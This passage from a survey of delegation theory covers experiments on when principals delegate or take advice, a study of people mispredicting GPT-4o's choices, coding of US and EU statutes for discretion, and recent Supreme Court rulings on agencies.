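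This result is consistent with Dessein's theorem, which assumes that the official already knows the state and always wants more than the minister does. The result also leaves out the cost of effort, on which Aghion and Tirole's argument depends. The minister has a reason to delegate if her main worry is that the official will not study the rivers at all. But if he is already studying the rivers that interest him, she may do better to keep the decision, so that he has to find out something she can use.

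An official may also learn selectively because he starts out with different beliefs from the minister. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that communication can then do as well as delegation. In one equilibrium, the minister always follows the official's recommendation, so the official investigates just as he would if the decision were his.

### Presidents who make policy themselves

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to American presidents who develop policy with their own White House staff. In the model, a president and an official both try to turn an aim into a workable plan. Each one's chance of success equals the effort they put in, and the square of that effort is subtracted from their payoff. The president then chooses among any workable plans and the existing policy.

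Suppose existing policy is at 0 and the president and an official both want to move it to 1. If the official works alone, he exerts an effort of 0.5. If the president also works on a plan, each exerts an effort of a third. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50% to 56%, but after subtracting his own effort the president gains 0.44 instead of 0.50, so he would do better to leave the work to an official who agrees with him.

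If the official wants to move policy in the opposite direction, the president is better off with his own staff. The official makes no effort, because the president would reject any plan the official liked, so the president gains nothing without a staff and 0.25 with one. A president who expects hostile agencies therefore has a reason to build up a central staff, even though it discourages officials who agree with him.

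Central policymaking also drives some zealots out. Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that a zealot who quits has "clean hands" and no longer suffers from the policy, whereas Gailmard and Patty's zealot minds the policy just as much after he leaves. If he stays, he must help carry out a policy he detests, but he may later serve a president he likes.

Suppose a hostile president moves policy from 0 to −0.3. Every official on the other side, moderate or extreme, loses 0.3, because policy is that much further from what he wants. Suppose there is also an even chance that the next president will want a policy of 1. An official who wants 1 expects to gain only 0.22 from serving under that president, so he quits now. An official who wants 2 or more expects to gain 0.375, because he hopes to persuade the new president to accept a larger change, so he stays.

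A few very moderate zealots also stay under a friendly but more extreme president, because his own staff may fail to produce a policy and they hope to write a milder one when that happens. Most moderates in the model eventually leave, and slackers replace them. After power has changed hands several times, an agency may contain only slackers and extremists. The president who causes these departures has already got the policy he wanted, so the damage falls mainly on his successors.

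### Rewarding expertise through pay and promotion

Gailmard and Patty exclude pay that depends on expertise. But a government can often test expertise and promote only those who pass. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, study an agency whose head sets the pay of clerks and managers and the standard for promotion. Managers propose policies, a task that zealots enjoy and slackers do not.

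In some agencies, the skills officials learn are worth little elsewhere. Suppose studying for promotion costs an official 0.5, and a zealot values the chance to make policy at 0.3. If promotion raises pay by more than 0.2 but less than 0.5, zealots will study and slackers will remain clerks, so the government does not need to know which officials are zealots.

In other agencies, studying also raises what an official could earn outside. Slackers then have a reason to become experts, contrary to Gailmard and Patty's result, but the agency cannot keep them without matching outside pay. If it pays managers up to 0.3 less than they could earn elsewhere, slackers leave after promotion and zealots stay. Cameron and colleagues give the example of bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose training is valuable to banks. In 2011, 8.7% of that office's employees left government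 service, compared with 4.6% at the Office of Public Debt, where skills were more specialised. The difference fits the model, although the offices differ in other ways that could also affect turnover.

In the same model, Aghion and Tirole's claim that checking discourages effort holds only if the agency's head would approve a proposal she has not investigated. Suppose a good project is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth -1. If 80% of the projects a manager likes are good for her, she approves his proposals unless she finds a problem. She approves 90% of them if she investigates half but only 80% if she investigates all, so he works less hard when she checks more. If only 30% of the projects he likes are good for her, she rejects every proposal she cannot confirm is good. She then approves 15% if she investigates half and 30% if she investigates all, so he works harder when she checks more.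 This second case never arises in Aghion and Tirole's model, because an uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal.

Pay and promotion cannot fully replace discretion, because they separate zealots from slackers only if managers have some influence over policy. In Cameron and colleagues' model, the value of a manager's post to a zealot, apart from pay, rises with the square of the chance that the head will approve a project he likes. If that chance halves, the value in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.075. The pay rise for promotion would then have to be between 0.425 and 0.5 to attract zealots but not slackers, and a government that misjudged it slightly would get either no experts or managers who do not care about policy.

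## Laboratory experiments: do people delegate when the models say they should?

A simple way to test the models is to set payoffs that make delegation the better choice and count how many people delegate. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) compared two games in which a principal who did not know the state could either hand the decision to an informed agent or keep it and hear the agent's cheap-talk advice.

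In one game, delegating was worse for the principal than keeping the decision, even if the agent's advice was uninformative. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told them the truth. In the other game, both sides were better off under delegation than in the only equilibrium with advice, where the agent's messages are uninformative. Principals delegated more often than not, as the theory predicts, but a noticeable minority kept the decision.

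That minority may have judged their agents correctly. Lai and Lim explain the minority's choice by *level-k* reasoning, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 agent might report the state truthfully, a level-1 principal would choose her best response to that, and so on. A principal who thinks her agent is not fully strategic expects useful advice, so she sees less reason to delegate. Some agents did pass on information, so these principals' beliefs fitted the people they were playing against, even though they delegated less than the equilibrium predicts.

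### Three projects and one conflict

The principal in those games had to delegate fully or not at all. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also let her restrict the agent's choice. Their 466 subjects, at the University of Amsterdam, played as managers (principals) and workers (agents). Sessions lasted about two hours, and subjects earned an average of €20 in one wave of sessions and nearly €26 in the other. There were three projects to choose from, and only the worker knew which of four states was true. The table gives the points for each combination of project and state, with the manager's first.

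| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In states 1, 2 and 3, the manager and the worker want the same project. In state 4, the manager wants A and the worker wants C, with B as a compromise. States 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and q is the total probability of these three states, where the two agree.

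A manager who allows all three projects gets her favourite in every state except state 4, where the worker takes C and leaves her 10 points. If she rules out C, he takes B in state 4 and she gets 80, but in state 3 she gets only 10 instead of 100. If she allows only A, she gets 120 in state 4 and 80 in state 1, but nothing in states 2 and 3. Her expected points are therefore

10 + 250q/3 with all three projects,

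80 − 50q/3 with A and B,

120 − 280q/3 with A alone.

Full delegation is best when q is above 0.7, and allowing only A and B is best when q is between 12/23 (about 0.52) and 0.7. Below that, the manager should allow only A, which amounts to not delegating. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran the game with q at 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4, one value in each range. At first they required managers to delegate and let them decide only which projects to allow.

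| Chance of agreement | Best set | Managers allowed three projects | Two projects | One project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | A, B and C | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.6 | A and B | 14% | 64% | 23% |
| 0.4 | A | 13% | 45% | 42% |

Managers became stricter as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but they allowed too many projects when agreement was unlikely. With q at 0.4, a manager can expect 83 points from allowing only A and 73 from allowing both A and B, yet managers allowed two projects slightly more often than one.

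When workers could choose any project in the conflict state, they mostly acted in their own interest, taking C in roughly 75% to 87% of cases and the compromise in the rest. Workers limited to A and B could punish managers for the restriction in state 3 by choosing A, which gives both players nothing instead of the 10 points each would get from B. They did this in at most 10% of cases.

### Asking instead of delegating

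Managers later chose between delegating, with any restrictions they liked, and asking the worker for a message before deciding themselves. They delegated in 37% of cases when q was 0.75, 35% when it was 0.6 and 29% when it was 0.4, but this trend was not statistically significant. Alignment mainly affected how much freedom managers gave when they delegated. The average number of projects they allowed fell from 2.7 to 2.0 to 1.6 as q fell. In some sessions, managers also played rounds in which they could only delegate fully or not at all, and they delegated in 15% of cases when q was 0.6 and 6% when it was 0.4.

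Dessein's theorem does not establish that delegation is better in this game, so a delegation rate of 37% is not necessarily too low. With q at 0.75, full delegation gives the manager 72.5 points on average. Asking for advice gives her 67.5 in one equilibrium and 74.1 in another.

In the better equilibrium, both players randomise. In the conflict state, the worker sometimes pretends that the state is 2 and sometimes that it is 3. If he says 2, the manager chooses B and he gets 80 points. If he says 3, she chooses C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. This also gives him 80 on average, so he has no reason to claim state 3 every time. In the flood-defence example, the minister never randomises because she has a single best budget after every message.

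The next table shows what managers earned in the rounds where they could not choose between the two arrangements. Each figure is the number of points above what they would have earned by always choosing A.

| Chance of agreement | Predicted gain from the best delegation | Actual gain from delegating | Actual gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
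| 0.4 | 0 | −9.5 | −3.5 |

Managers earned more by asking their workers than by delegating to them at all three values of q, though the difference is statistically significant only at q = 0.6. So the managers who kept the decision were not obviously giving up money. When q was 0.4, they would have earned the most by ignoring their workers and always choosing A.

Managers seem to have relied on experience when deciding whether to delegate. Those who had earned more from delegating than from asking in the compulsory rounds were more likely to delegate later. Their answers to a questionnaire about control, power and authority did not predict what they chose.

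### Why advice tells managers more than it should

When interests agreed, workers almost always told the truth. In the conflict state, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% of cases when q was 0.75, 7% when it was 0.6 and 12% when it was 0.4. In the rest, they nearly always steered the manager towards B or C. A manager could therefore trust a recommendation of A, but not one of C. When q was 0.75, managers followed a recommendation of C about half the time.

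When q was 0.4, messages depended strongly on the state and managers often acted on them, even though in equilibrium the manager chooses A whatever she hears. Agents who reveal more than equilibrium predicts are *over-communicating*, a common finding in experiments with cheap talk. Informative messages are less surprising at the two higher values of q, because the equilibrium with random choices already predicts them.

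One possible reason is that people dislike lying. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this separately by giving each worker a number from 1 to 6 to report to a manager and paying more for higher reports. In this test, 34% of workers always told the truth and 39% always reported 6. But the truthful workers were hardly more likely than the others to tell the truth in the conflict state of the main game. The wording of the messages made some difference. When q was 0.6, workers who could only make statements about the state were honest in 16% of conflict cases, compared with 2.5% for those who could only make recommendations.

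Credulous managers are another possible reason. In the number game, 47% of managers believed every report, even a report of 6. Even a few credulous managers could have a large effect. Suppose one manager in five takes messages literally and the rest choose A whatever they hear. A worker in state 2 gets nothing from the sceptics, but if he truthfully recommends B he gets 100 points from each credulous manager, or 20 on average. He therefore tells the truth, and his message becomes informative for the sceptics as well. This mechanism fits the overall pattern of messages, but the direct measures of credulity give it little support. A manager's credulity in the number game only weakly predicted whether she followed advice in the main game.

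Level-k reasoning fits the results less well. If level-0 workers are honest and level-0 managers believe them, a worker who reasons three steps ahead should recommend B in state 3, because he expects managers to distrust a recommendation of C. But workers in state 3 overwhelmingly recommended C.

### Free conversation and conflicting advice

The messages in Amsterdam came from a fixed list, but Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, found that people lie much less when they can write freely. In their game, a manager oversees two agents who both gain if they follow the same course, like two shops whose firm saves money when they stock the same products. Each agent prefers a different course. The agents know which one gives the largest total payoff, but the manager does not. They can also settle on a safe outcome that pays them equally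 and requires no information but gives up some of the possible gain.

Brandts and Cooper varied who made the decision and how people could communicate. When agents decided for themselves with no communication or only fixed messages, they often failed to coordinate, and the group earned less than in the safe outcome. With free-form chat they coordinated, but they chose the safe outcome more often than the best one. Adding advice from the manager helped little. When the manager decided using fixed messages from the agents, they lied so often that she did no better than the safe outcome.

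Groups beat the safe outcome only when the manager kept control and all three members could chat freely. They then obtained about half of the possible extra gain. The agents almost never lied, and they did not lie more when lying paid better, although the standard prediction for this case is that agents tell the manager nothing useful.

It is unclear why chat reduced lying. Brandts and Cooper ran a follow-up with fixed messages that copied several features of chat, but lying fell by less than half as much as with real chat, and the groups did no better. The same three people played together throughout, so they could have punished a liar later, but they could also have done so with fixed messages. The result suggests that advice given in ordinary conversation is more useful than the models predict. It is weaker evidence about delegating to a single official, who does not have to coordinate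 with a colleague before setting a budget.

More advisers do not necessarily help. Suppose a legislature that is free to amend bills hears from one committee that wants £10 million more than it does. In theory, its expected loss is 0.031, and hearing from a second committee that wants £10 million less should reduce this to about 0.005 in one equilibrium and to zero in another. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in the laboratory in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* and found that the second committee did not significantly improve the legislature's overall payoff. When people playing the legislature received only one recommendation, they tended to follow it, and it usually reflected the state at least roughly. When they received two that conflicted, they tended to ignore both, which Battaglini and colleagues call the "confusion effect".

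The same experiment compared this open rule with a closed rule, which left the legislature only a veto over one committee's proposal. Policy drifted away from the legislature's ideal under the closed rule but not under the open rule. The closed rule made only slightly better use of the committees' information, partly because committees under the open rule revealed more than Gilligan and Krehbiel's model predicts. Overall, the legislature did about equally well under both rules, and better under both when the committees' biases were smaller.

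### Keeping authority at a price

A principal who keeps a decision because she expects honest advice may be acting sensibly. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a game in which keeping the decision was usually a mistake. They based the game on Aghion and Tirole's model, where both sides must work to find out which projects are good. Their 504 subjects, mostly students at two universities in Zurich, earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs (about $35) in the hour-long main sessions.

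Each pair saw 35 cards face down. One was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the rest were worth nothing. One more card, face up, was worth 10 points to each player. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or irreversibly give it to the agent. Both then chose how hard to search. Each gave up 25e² points for a probability e of learning what every card was worth, so a 50% chance took about 6 points. The player without authority could recommend a card, and the player with authority then chose one.

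Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other player's. Each row of the table is a separate version of the game.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's earnings if she kept authority | Principal's earnings if she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
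| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals delegated more often when it was in their interest, as the model predicts, but even then they kept authority in most cases. Those who delegated earned 30% to 45% more than those who kept it. This comparison is imperfect because principals chose whether to delegate, so Fehr and colleagues also asked them how hard they expected their agents to work. In the version in the bottom row, 92% of decisions to keep authority were unprofitable given the principal's own expectations, assuming she would have searched sensibly after delegating.

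More practice reduced the reluctance to delegate but did not remove it. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, the 32 principals delegated in 56.5% of cases during the second half.

Authority also affected effort more than the model predicts. Players with authority searched too hard, while between 30% and 50% of those without it did not search at all. Not searching was rarely sensible. In the version where each player gets 20 points from the other's favourite, an agent without authority gives up only 0.06 points in effort for a 5% chance of success, which is worth about 0.7 points to him if the principal searches as hard as predicted. These results strengthen Aghion and Tirole's argument that an agent works harder when he has authority. A principal who keeps a decision may lose more of her agent's effort than material rewards alone would suggest.

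Fehr and colleagues trace much of the reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. When the agent chose his own favourite card, principals who had already found theirs were less likely to delegate again than principals who had not. Both earned the same 35 points, so their earnings gave them no reason to act differently in the next round. Principals also delegated more often in a version where they could never learn the facts and so could not be overruled, even though delegation was less profitable there. Reluctant principals may have been trying to avoid regret, since a principal who finds her favourite card after delegating knows that she could have chosen it.

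This may also explain why the Amsterdam managers showed no sign of paying for control. They learned the state only from their workers, so a worker could never overrule something a manager had found out for herself. A minister who has a report from her own engineers is more like the Zurich principal, and she may find it harder to delegate for that reason.

A principal may also want to decide for the sake of deciding. This motive is hard to measure, because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect a better result or dislike the risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate it from the practical benefits of control. A large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond those benefits. Bartling and colleagues suggest that this may be why managers value power and why it is often so hard to move decision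 rights from one person to another.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report the same preference among subjects in France and Japan. Their experiments tested for desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. People who resist delegating may therefore care more about depending on themselves than about having power over the agent.

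### Misjudging what an AI agent will choose

To delegate sensibly, a principal has to predict what her agent will do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people predict an AI agent. The 300 participants, recruited in the United States through an online platform in January 2025, each made nine choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. They then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when told to choose for a busy user. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 10 cents.

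| Choice | People's own average | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many, out of 200 | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every task, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. In eight of the nine tasks, it lay between the two, only 8% to 20% of the way from people's average to GPT-4o's. In the other task, the bet with a 35% chance of winning, people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would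 give away about 3.5 more. People who used AI more often were no more accurate.

In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices instead. These people projected their own tastes about as much, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth.

The participants in these experiments did not delegate any decisions. He and colleagues work out the consequences in a model where a person can guess, make an effort to study the problem, or delegate it to an AI agent. Suppose the minister notices only half of the AI agent's bias. If it overspends by £60 million, she thinks it overspends by £30 million, which would give a loss of 0.09. She prefers guessing to delegating, because guessing gives a loss of 0.083. If a less biased version overspends by £50 million, she thinks it overspends by £25 million, which would give a loss of 0.063. She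 now delegates unless she can study the budget with little effort, and her true loss is 0.25. The less biased agent makes her worse off because she starts to rely on it too soon.

Expecting the AI agent to share her tastes has a similar effect. Suppose the agent sets the budget an average minister would want. This minister wants £45 million more and assumes the agent will make up 40% of the difference. She expects a shortfall of only £27 million, so she delegates instead of guessing, and loses 0.20. If she wanted £50 million more than average, she would expect a shortfall of £30 million and keep the decision. She would then lose at most 0.083, so she would be better off with the more unusual taste.

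These mistakes lead people to delegate too much to AI agents, while the Zurich subjects delegated too little to people. We don't know how the two tendencies combine, because the subjects who misjudged GPT-4o never had to give up a decision. The first mistake may change in size with newer models, whose choices may be closer to what people expect. He and colleagues expect the projection of personal tastes to last longer, because people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same AI agent.

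### From students to ministers

Most participants in these experiments played for the price of a meal or two, but their choices still help explain why people depart from the models. In Zurich, the software made delegation irreversible and both players knew all the payoffs, as the model requires. When principals there refused to delegate, the cause must have been how people think or what they want, rather than imperfect commitment. Differences between versions of a game, such as fixed messages and free chat, are also more likely to carry over to government than the exact percentages.

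A delegation rate of 37% or 43% in the laboratory is weak evidence of how often ministers delegate. A minister risks her reputation and career, which could make her less willing to delegate. It could also make her more willing, since Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite experiments in which people delegate to shift responsibility onto someone else. Experimenters usually assign roles at random, whereas ministers have chosen a career of making decisions for others. If people who enjoy control are more likely to seek office, student samples understate ministers' reluctance to delegate.

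Advice may be more honest in government than in the fixed-message experiments. Officials advise ministers in their own words, and they work with the same minister for months or years, so she has time to catch them lying, whereas the Amsterdam and Zurich players met a randomly chosen partner in each round. But an official whose programme is at stake has far more to gain from misleading her than a student playing for a few extra points.

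Learning is also easier in the laboratory. Managers in Amsterdam saw their earnings after every round and adjusted how often they delegated. A minister may set only a few flood-defence budgets and never find out what the right figures were, so she is unlikely to learn that she should have left them to her official. Field experiments that change what real officials are allowed to decide avoid some of these problems.

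## Statutes: how much legislatures delegate, and to whom

When legislatures delegate, they specify in law which official may decide, on what matters and under what conditions. Researchers can therefore compare the discretion a legislature gives a friendly executive with what it gives a hostile one. To compare laws on subjects as different as tariffs and air pollution, they need a common measure of discretion.

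### Turning a law into a number

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their model on 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992. They extended a list that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled for *Divided We Govern* (1991) and worked from published summaries of each law's main provisions.

They first calculated the share of provisions that give the executive authority to make policy, the *delegation ratio*. They then checked each law for fourteen kinds of procedural constraint, such as time limits, reporting duties, public hearings and rights of appeal. The share of these that a law contains is its *constraint ratio*. The two combine into one index:

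discretion = delegation ratio × (1 − constraint ratio).

If half of a law's provisions delegate and it has no constraints, it scores 0.5. If it has all fourteen, it scores zero.

The table shows the arithmetic using the 1988 base-closure law as an example. The coding is a rough one based on the book's description of the law, not Epstein and O'Halloran's own score.

| Provision | Delegates? | Kinds of constraint |
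|---|---|---|
| The defense secretary appoints a twelve-member commission | Yes | Consultation with Congress; limit on who may join the staff |
| The commission lists bases to close | Yes | Savings must cover costs within six years |
| The secretary accepts or rejects the whole list | Yes | Fifteen-day time limit; approval by a second official |
| Congress has 45 working days to reject the whole list | No | Congressional review |
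| Opponents have 60 days to challenge a closure's environmental study in court | No | Appeals |

Three of the five provisions delegate, so the delegation ratio is 0.6. The law has seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, so the constraint ratio is 0.5. Together, these ratios give a discretion score of 0.3. A coder who listed the six-year rule as a separate provision would get a delegation ratio of 0.5 and a discretion score of 0.25.

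The index gives the same weight to appointing the commission as to choosing the bases. It also records only whether a kind of constraint is present. The 60-day limit on lawsuits made closures easier, but it lowers the score because it is classed under appeals. Such errors matter less in an average over many laws, unless they are more common under one kind of government than another.

Some laws are easy to classify by how much they delegate. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11%, which left the executive nothing to decide. The 1970 Clean Air Act required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency decide what "best" meant. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which predates the sample, let the president cut tariffs on his own by up to 50%, a limit that resembles a cap in the formal models.

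### Divided government, uncertainty and the choice of agency

Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave the executive less discretion under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Discretion also fell as those opponents held more seats. Members of the president's party were more likely to vote to delegate. These results support the ally principle, under which agents get more discretion when their preferences are closer to the principal's.

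Epstein and O'Halloran's data also support the prediction that legislatures delegate more when they are more uncertain about policy. Laws from the House Armed Services Committee delegated most, while those from the committees on taxation, the budget and the House's own rules and administration delegated least. Epstein and O'Halloran also used the number of hearings a committee held as one sign of how much information its subject required, and found more discretion where committees held more hearings. Hearings are an imperfect measure, because committees also hold them to attract publicity or to question officials about powers they already have. Defence is also unusual because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief.

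Delegation in agriculture and public works is harder to explain. Legislators are expected to keep control of these subjects because they can use them to send money to their own districts, yet the laws delegated a good deal of authority. This may be because members can support a farm programme without wanting to settle every payment themselves.

Epstein and O'Halloran ranked agencies by their distance from the president. His own office was closest, followed by the cabinet departments, and independent commissions were much further away. Under divided government, Congress more often chose agencies further from him. David Lewis reached a similar result in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), which covers agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Sean Farhang and Miranda Yaver, in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (2016), found that Congress split the task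 of carrying out a law among more agencies when government was divided.

This is evidence for the claim about selection, although the officials Congress was choosing among differed in more than bias. A commission also has several members with fixed terms, and often must include members of both parties.

### Counting words

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a simpler measure, the length of a law. They argued that a legislature limits an agency by writing detailed instructions, so among laws on the same subject, a longer one should leave less discretion. They compared US state laws that moved patients in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, into managed care. Almost every state faced this problem in the 1990s.

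Huber and Shipan found that laws were longer where the legislature and the governor were in conflict, but mainly in states whose legislatures had the capacity to write detailed laws. They measured capacity largely by legislators' pay. A poorly paid, part-time legislature may distrust the governor's agency as much as a professional legislature does but still have to rely on it.

The flood-defence example shows why. The chamber loses 0.031 if it writes the budget itself with a committee whose bias is £10 million. If the agency's bias rises from £10 million to £25 million, the loss from delegating under the best cap rises from 0.009 to 0.042. If the effort of drafting adds 0.005 to a professional legislature's loss, writing the law itself brings a total loss of 0.036, so it now does better not to delegate. If the same effort adds 0.02 for a part-time legislature, the total is 0.051, so it continues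 to delegate.

Huber and Shipan also found that laws were shorter in states where legislators could later block an agency's rules. A legislature with that power has less need to spell everything out in the law.

They then compared labour laws in nineteen parliamentary democracies. When one party has a majority, it both passes the laws and runs the departments, so it has little reason to restrict its ministers. In a coalition, each party has to worry about the departments its partners run. A minority government needs the votes of parties that run no departments. Laws were longer under both coalition and minority governments, as this reasoning predicts.

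The ally principle therefore has support in both settings, but a legislature can reduce a distant agent's discretion only if it can write the policy itself.

### The European Union and computer-read laws

In the European Union, member governments acting through the Council of Ministers can leave a law's details to the European Commission or to their own national administrations. Fabio Franchino applied a version of Epstein and O'Halloran's index to 158 major European laws and developed the theory further in *The Powers of the Union* (2007).

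He found that the Council relied mainly on national administrations. The Commission received more discretion when the Council could pass a law by qualified majority, and national administrations received more when every government had to agree. A government with a veto can refuse any law that limits its own officials' discretion. Under majority voting, a government that loses the vote may carry out the law half-heartedly, so the majority has more reason to trust the Commission. The Commission also received more discretion where the work needed general management, and national administrations where it needed specialised technical knowledge.

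Franchino's results fit the ally principle less closely than the American ones, because the Council is made up of several principals, the member governments. Each government's closest ally is usually its own administration, whose preferences may be far from those of the other governments. The voting rule determines which government's ally gets discretion.

Hand-coding limited these studies to a few hundred laws or a single subject. Matia Vannoni, Elliott Ash and Massimo Morelli, in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (2021), used software that identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence. It can distinguish "the commissioner may set fees", which grants authority, from "the commissioner shall publish accounts", which imposes a duty. In US state laws, they found that legislatures delegated more to governors under unified government and wrote more detailed laws after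 reforms made agencies more independent. Both findings support the claim about discretion, since an independent agency is freer to follow its own preferences.

In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (2020), Jason Anastasopoulos and Anthony Bertelli trained a program on a tenth of the provisions that researchers had coded by hand in earlier European work. The program reproduced the original measures and an important finding, and they then applied it to European directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. These results are better evidence that the coding is repeatable than that the ally principle is true, because a program trained on human coding also learns any mistake in how the coders defined discretion.

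### Disputes over the evidence

A long law does not necessarily restrict anyone. Congress could spend a hundred pages creating ten new programmes and give an agency wide discretion over each. Huber and Shipan reply that they compared laws on one subject, and that they found mostly policy instructions when they read the Medicaid laws. This is a good defence of the Medicaid comparison, but a weaker one for labour laws in different countries, which vary in legal tradition as well as in trust between parties. Epstein and O'Halloran avoid the problem by using the share of provisions that delegate, but they must then treat all provisions as equally important.

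Divided government may also affect which laws pass. If it mostly produced tax and budget laws, while unified government created new regulatory programmes, discretion would differ even if legislators paid no attention to the president's party. Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government, but the mix of subjects could still differ. The Medicaid study is more convincing here because it covers only one subject. A president can also veto bills he dislikes, so the laws that survive divided government may be those on which the two sides were unusually close. This selection effect would make the data understate the effect of conflict.

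Party is a crude measure of conflict. For much of the period, southern Democrats disagreed with Democratic presidents on civil rights more than many Republicans did. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore also measured conflict by the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that Congress and the president could not agree to change. This measure still uses the president's preferences, but the agent is the agency, and its staff may want something else. In *Separated Powers in the United States* (2012), Joshua Clinton and colleagues surveyed senior federal officials to place their agencies on the same ideological scale as presidents and members of Congress.

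Another objection is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. The base closures look like an example. The Pentagon had planned to shrink Loring Air Force Base in Maine, which had become less important as aircraft gained range and nuclear submarines arrived, but dropped the plan after local opponents organised and the Senate voted to protect the base. Members who let a commission choose which bases to close could tell voters that they had not chosen the local one.

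But Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates less when the other party holds the presidency. If avoiding blame were the main motive, it should delegate more then, because the other party could take the blame. Distrust also mattered in the base closures. By their account, the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed a list in 1990 on which more than 99% of the lost jobs were in Democratic districts. Congress may have wanted somebody else to choose the bases so that it could avoid blame, but distrusted the Defense Department too much to want it to choose them.

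### What judges have done to the options

In Epstein and O'Halloran's model, Congress chooses between writing a policy and delegating it, and any limits it sets hold. But courts can change both the limits and the agents available to Congress. For example, many laws once let Congress, or just one chamber, cancel an agency's decision without the president's agreement. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress had adopted nearly 300 of these "legislative vetoes" over fifty years when the Court rejected the practice in 1983. Because of that ruling, Congress could stop the 1988 base closures only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

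For forty years, courts accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous law, a rule known as *Chevron* deference, so Congress could delegate by leaving a term undefined. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion openly, for instance by authorising whatever rules the agency finds "appropriate", but judges decide how far that discretion extends. The ruling remains in force, and the majority in *Slaughter* cited it.

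Legislatures are predicted to write shorter, vaguer laws for agencies they trust. Since 2024, however, vagueness may transfer part of the decision to a judge, whose preferences Congress neither chose nor knows in advance. A legislature that wants to give a trusted agency discretion now has to do so explicitly, which could make the law longer. Word counts from before and after 2024 are therefore not directly comparable, and a score based on old laws may overstate the discretion that agencies still have under them.

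*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned how much Congress may delegate. The Federal Communications Commission collects contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax because it had set no numerical limit on the total. The Court disagreed, six to three. It held that Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle", and that the instruction to raise what is "sufficient" for defined purposes did so by setting both a minimum and a maximum.

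The ruling leaves Congress free to delegate without setting a figure, an option on which the prediction about uncertainty depends. If the challengers had won, Congress might have had to set a figure even when it knew too little to choose one. A cap helps a principal who can calculate a good one, but a cap set far above any likely need would satisfy a legal rule without restraining anybody. The intelligible-principle test still applies, though its future may not be secure. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to the broad lawmaking powers that agencies now hold and asked what, if anything, the Court would do about them.

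### Independent agencies after *Slaughter*

*Slaughter* affects the prediction that Congress will turn to independent agencies when it distrusts the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled, six to three, that he was entitled to do so. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal.

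The Supreme Court majority argued that independence insulates an agency from the president but not from politics, and tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Epstein and O'Halloran give a similar explanation for why Congress values independence, but the Court treated this as a reason against independence.

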